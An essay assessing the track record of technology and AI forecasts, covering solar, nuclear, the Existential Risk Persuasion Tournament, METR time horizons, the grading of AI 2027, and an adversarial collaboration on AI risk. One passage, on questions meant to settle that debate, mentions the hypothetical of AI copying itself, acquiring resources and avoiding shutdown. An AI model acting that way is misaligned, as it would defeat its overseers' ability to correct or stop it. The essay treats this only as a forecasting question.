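A forecaster who follows Lindy's law expects a trend to last for a while. Official bodies have often expected trends to end soon, and some of their largest errors came from predicting an end too early. Forecasters who expected a trend to continue have sometimes been wrong by just as much.

### Levelling off too soon

In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,400 GW by the end of 2023.

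The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, which would have taken solar capacity from its 2009 level to about 110 GW in 2023, less than a tenth of the real figure. Capacity had grown by almost 40% a year from 2000 to 2009, and continuing at that rate would have given about 2,000 GW in 2023, roughly 40% too high.

In the agency's defence, its main scenario assumed that governments would add no new policies, and it says its scenarios are not forecasts. Generous subsidies, first in Germany and later in China, explain part of the growth. But the agency kept projecting through most of the 2010s that yearly installations would level off, long after the pattern of errors was clear.

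The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates. Its demographers long assumed that countries would settle at about 2.1 children per woman, the rate at which a population replaces itself. Later they assumed that very low rates would recover. In the UN's 2012 projections, for example, South Korea's rate rose gradually from about 1.3, but it fell to 0.72 in 2023. The UN forecast total population much more accurately. Its 1958 projection of 6.28 billion for the year 2000 was only about 3% too high, partly because errors for different regions cancelled out.

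Whether a forecast looks right can depend a lot on when it is checked. Theodore Modis predicted that internet use would settle near 72%, and for years he looked right. In the World Bank's figures, the US share was about 72% in 2010 and only 75% in 2015. By 2016 it was above 85%, a jump too large to be entirely real, and it has kept rising.

The UN had a weaker reason than Modis to expect a trend to level off, because internet use cannot exceed 100% of people, but birth rates can keep falling below the replacement rate.

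### Carrying on too long

Henry Adams, who expected technological progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025, started from coal. As Fisher and Severini recount, he set out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 and later extended it to human thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a moving body. Nobody can score the claim about thought, but the coal trend can be checked. Adams wrote that world output had doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900. From about 0.8 billion tonnes in 1900, the same rate would give

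0.8 × 2^12.5 ≈ 4,600 billion tonnes

in 2025, which is about four times the world's known reserves. Actual output is about 9 billion tonnes. It did keep growing, but each doubling took an average of about 36 years.

Nuclear power is a more recent case. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected about 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but actual capacity that year was about 350 GW. Reactors became more expensive and slower to build, demand for electricity grew less than planners expected, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power.

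The nuclear forecasters expected growth to slow. Going from roughly 60 GW in 1974 to 4,450 GW in 2000 requires growth of 18% a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s. The solar forecasters also expected a slowdown, but they assumed far too much of one, while the nuclear forecasters assumed far too little. A forecaster who knew how each technology was built might have done better. Factories can make millions of identical solar panels and improve the process as they go, whereas a reactor is a huge construction project that takes years and needs a licence. But this explanation is easier to give in hindsight, and few people gave it in 1974 or 2009.

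### Reviews of many forecasts

One could keep adding cases to either list, such as plane speeds, which stopped rising in 1976. But people mostly remember the spectacular failures, so a fairer test is to start with a set of forecasts and score all of them.

Even a large set of forecasts can contain very little independent evidence. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a fall of 23%, while the actual rate produced a fall of 80%. All 2,905 projections concern one technology in one decade, so they amount to a single mistake. Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey found the opposite error in *What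 Can History Teach Us?* (2002), a review of long-term forecasts of American energy use. Actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecast range.

Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with extrapolations from past costs. The extrapolations were more accurate overall, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

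The broadest review is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues. They found that forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on judgment, and that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether a development would happen, while quantitative methods gave the best predictions of when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too early as too late, which is good evidence against any general rule that people overestimate or underestimate new technology.

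Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Richard Albright had reported a similar pattern in 2002, after checking 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. About 80% of their predictions about computing and communications came true on time, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the underlying components. His finding, like Farmer and Lafond's tests on technology costs, supports extrapolation where a long, regular trend exists.

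Hit rates on their own are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A success rate of 48% would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for safe ones. Readers can't tell which kind these were without a probability for each forecast or a simple forecasting method to compare the results with.

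### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known test of AI forecasts began just before ChatGPT was released. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people to give probabilities on questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in the fields concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute later scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

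On AI the two groups differed. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that then occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
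| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single such result doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. Four are stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the results were closely related, since better language models raised all the scores. If the Olympiad result, which both groups thought least likely, would have guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four rises to 8.6% on the experts' figures and 2.3% on the superforecasters', a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably nearer this lower figure.

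The experts' advantage also disappears in other fields. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all these fields, so they came closer on AI, where progress was fast, and missed by more on climate technology, where it was slow. Their record looks more like consistent optimism about their own fields than an ability to tell which technologies will take off.

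Neither group's typical member beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who expects business as usual will do well on such questions. The result is therefore better evidence for extrapolating in ordinary years than when a revolution may be starting.

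### Forecasts overtaken within months

More recent forecasters knew about ChatGPT, but many still underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

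The panel's forecast was clearly wrong, but the measure is noisy. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the set's 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each. The forecast for 2030 is therefore three correct answers higher than the one for 2026.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

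The experts seem to have extended the old trend and ignored the faster one. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, which is METR's rate for 2019–2025. For later years they expected even slower growth. At the old rate, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert put this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

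These surprises have changed the panel's long-run views only slightly. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose by 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

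People who follow AI closely have also been wrong. On 14 January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her figure in case the recent acceleration was real. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours.

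No measured horizon had exceeded 24 hours at that point, so Cotra abandoned her forecast before it had been proved wrong. Her new guess required horizons to double about every three and a half months, a rate between the two faster ones that METR has estimated. One very uncertain score is weak evidence for such a large revision, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She also suggested that very long projects may be easier for AI than their length implies, because people can usually divide a year of work into many shorter pieces.

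### Faster than expected, slower than *AI 2027*

AI progress has also fallen short of some forecasts. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the numerical predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had forecast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, even at the start of 2025.

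The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so AI Futures Project prefers the 65%. It graded its own work, although it published each prediction and result so that others could check.

If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than during 2027. With slower growth in computing and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The gap looks larger when measured by time horizons. On the scenario's schedule, AI would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's three hours in May, the horizon would have to double five times in under eight months, or about once every 45 days. Even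 METR's fastest estimate was only half that rate.

So progress has been faster than people who extended the old trend predicted, but slower than predicted by those who expected research to accelerate sharply. Forecasters with views in between may have done best, at least for one year. Epoch AI later analysed a survey of 421 people conducted in early 2025. Most respondents were junior AI professionals, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

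| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
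| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They covered a year or less, so it would be unfair to compare them with forecasts from 2022. Participants also answered at different times, and OpenAI's o3 had already scored far above some of the starting values. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

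### Ability, revenue and everyday use

People often say that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what it will change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals still had too few radiologists in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020, but there were none that year.

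The roboticist Rodney Brooks became known as a forecaster for disputing such claims. In January 2018 he published dated predictions up to 2050, which he reviews every year. In the first review, Brooks (2019) repeated his prediction that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks had ruled out remote driving, so he could object that Waymo's staff help the cars remotely, but the staff only advise the cars and do not steer them. His date was therefore probably about eight years too late, while Musk's was far too early.

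Revenue doesn't fit the summary. The participants in the 2025 survey underestimated it by nearly half. Some of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, the growth many participants assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for its leading company, while OpenAI's actual figure was about $20 billion. The survey participants also expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

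Forecasters seem to have underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how soon jobs, streets and public opinion would change. This is consistent with adoption surveys, which show that most firms use AI only lightly. The evidence that forecasters overestimated the speed of change is weaker, because it consists mostly of well-known anecdotes. Nobody has scored a large set of predictions about AI's effects on work or productivity.

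### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other side's views on AI much over four months in the 2022 tournament, even though they studied each other's reasons and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version called an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. All the worried participants were domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and in video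 calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4, so the drop was not all due to persuasion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also published a journal paper on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

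Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor do different expectations for the next few years explain much of it. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. One typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be about 30 points apart if the answer was yes and 19 if it was no. Weighted by how likely they thought each answer was, the expected gap was about 21.5 points, only 5% smaller than before. Most of that change would come from worried participants becoming less worried if the answer was no.

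Beliefs about the general pace of change explain more. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the skeptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried group. But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

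Over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Some of this agreement comes from counting more kinds of harm, so the study can't show how much of the original gap was about speed. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

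They also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's announcement thought this was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a case depends on them.

But either side's argument can be presented as the long one. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8^5, or 33%. If survival requires five such things instead, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. The first point in the worried group's summary of its own position was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Distrust of long arguments therefore favours the skeptics only if one already thinks that things stay roughly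 as they are unless something special happens.

### What a good record can't show

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Forecasters who were accurate in the short term therefore didn't share a view of the long term that others could adopt.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because quiet years hardly distinguish someone who can foresee a revolution from someone who never expects one. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 0.1% chance of a technological revolution in the next year and another always gives 2%. After ten years without one, the record favours the first by only

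(0.999/0.98)^10 ≈ 1.2 to 1.

It would take more than 150 years without a revolution to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who considers one less likely, while a single revolution would immediately give the same odds in favor of the other. Until then, the two forecasters' scores will depend almost entirely on how well they predict elections, prices and benchmark results.

A striking success is also weaker evidence than it looks if people notice it only afterwards. If 200 people write detailed scenarios and each has a 2% chance of being impressively right by luck, about four will seem to have unusual foresight. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions are better evidence because they were specific and he followed them with more forecasts that others could grade. But his record so far covers the years before any revolution of the kind he expects. The same is true of *Situational Awareness*,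 a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the series' eight main predictions on track, one wrong, and four still open or too early to grade.

Longer tests are rare. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, worked with colleagues to score forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but that advantage did not carry over to predicting which borders would change.

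The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.
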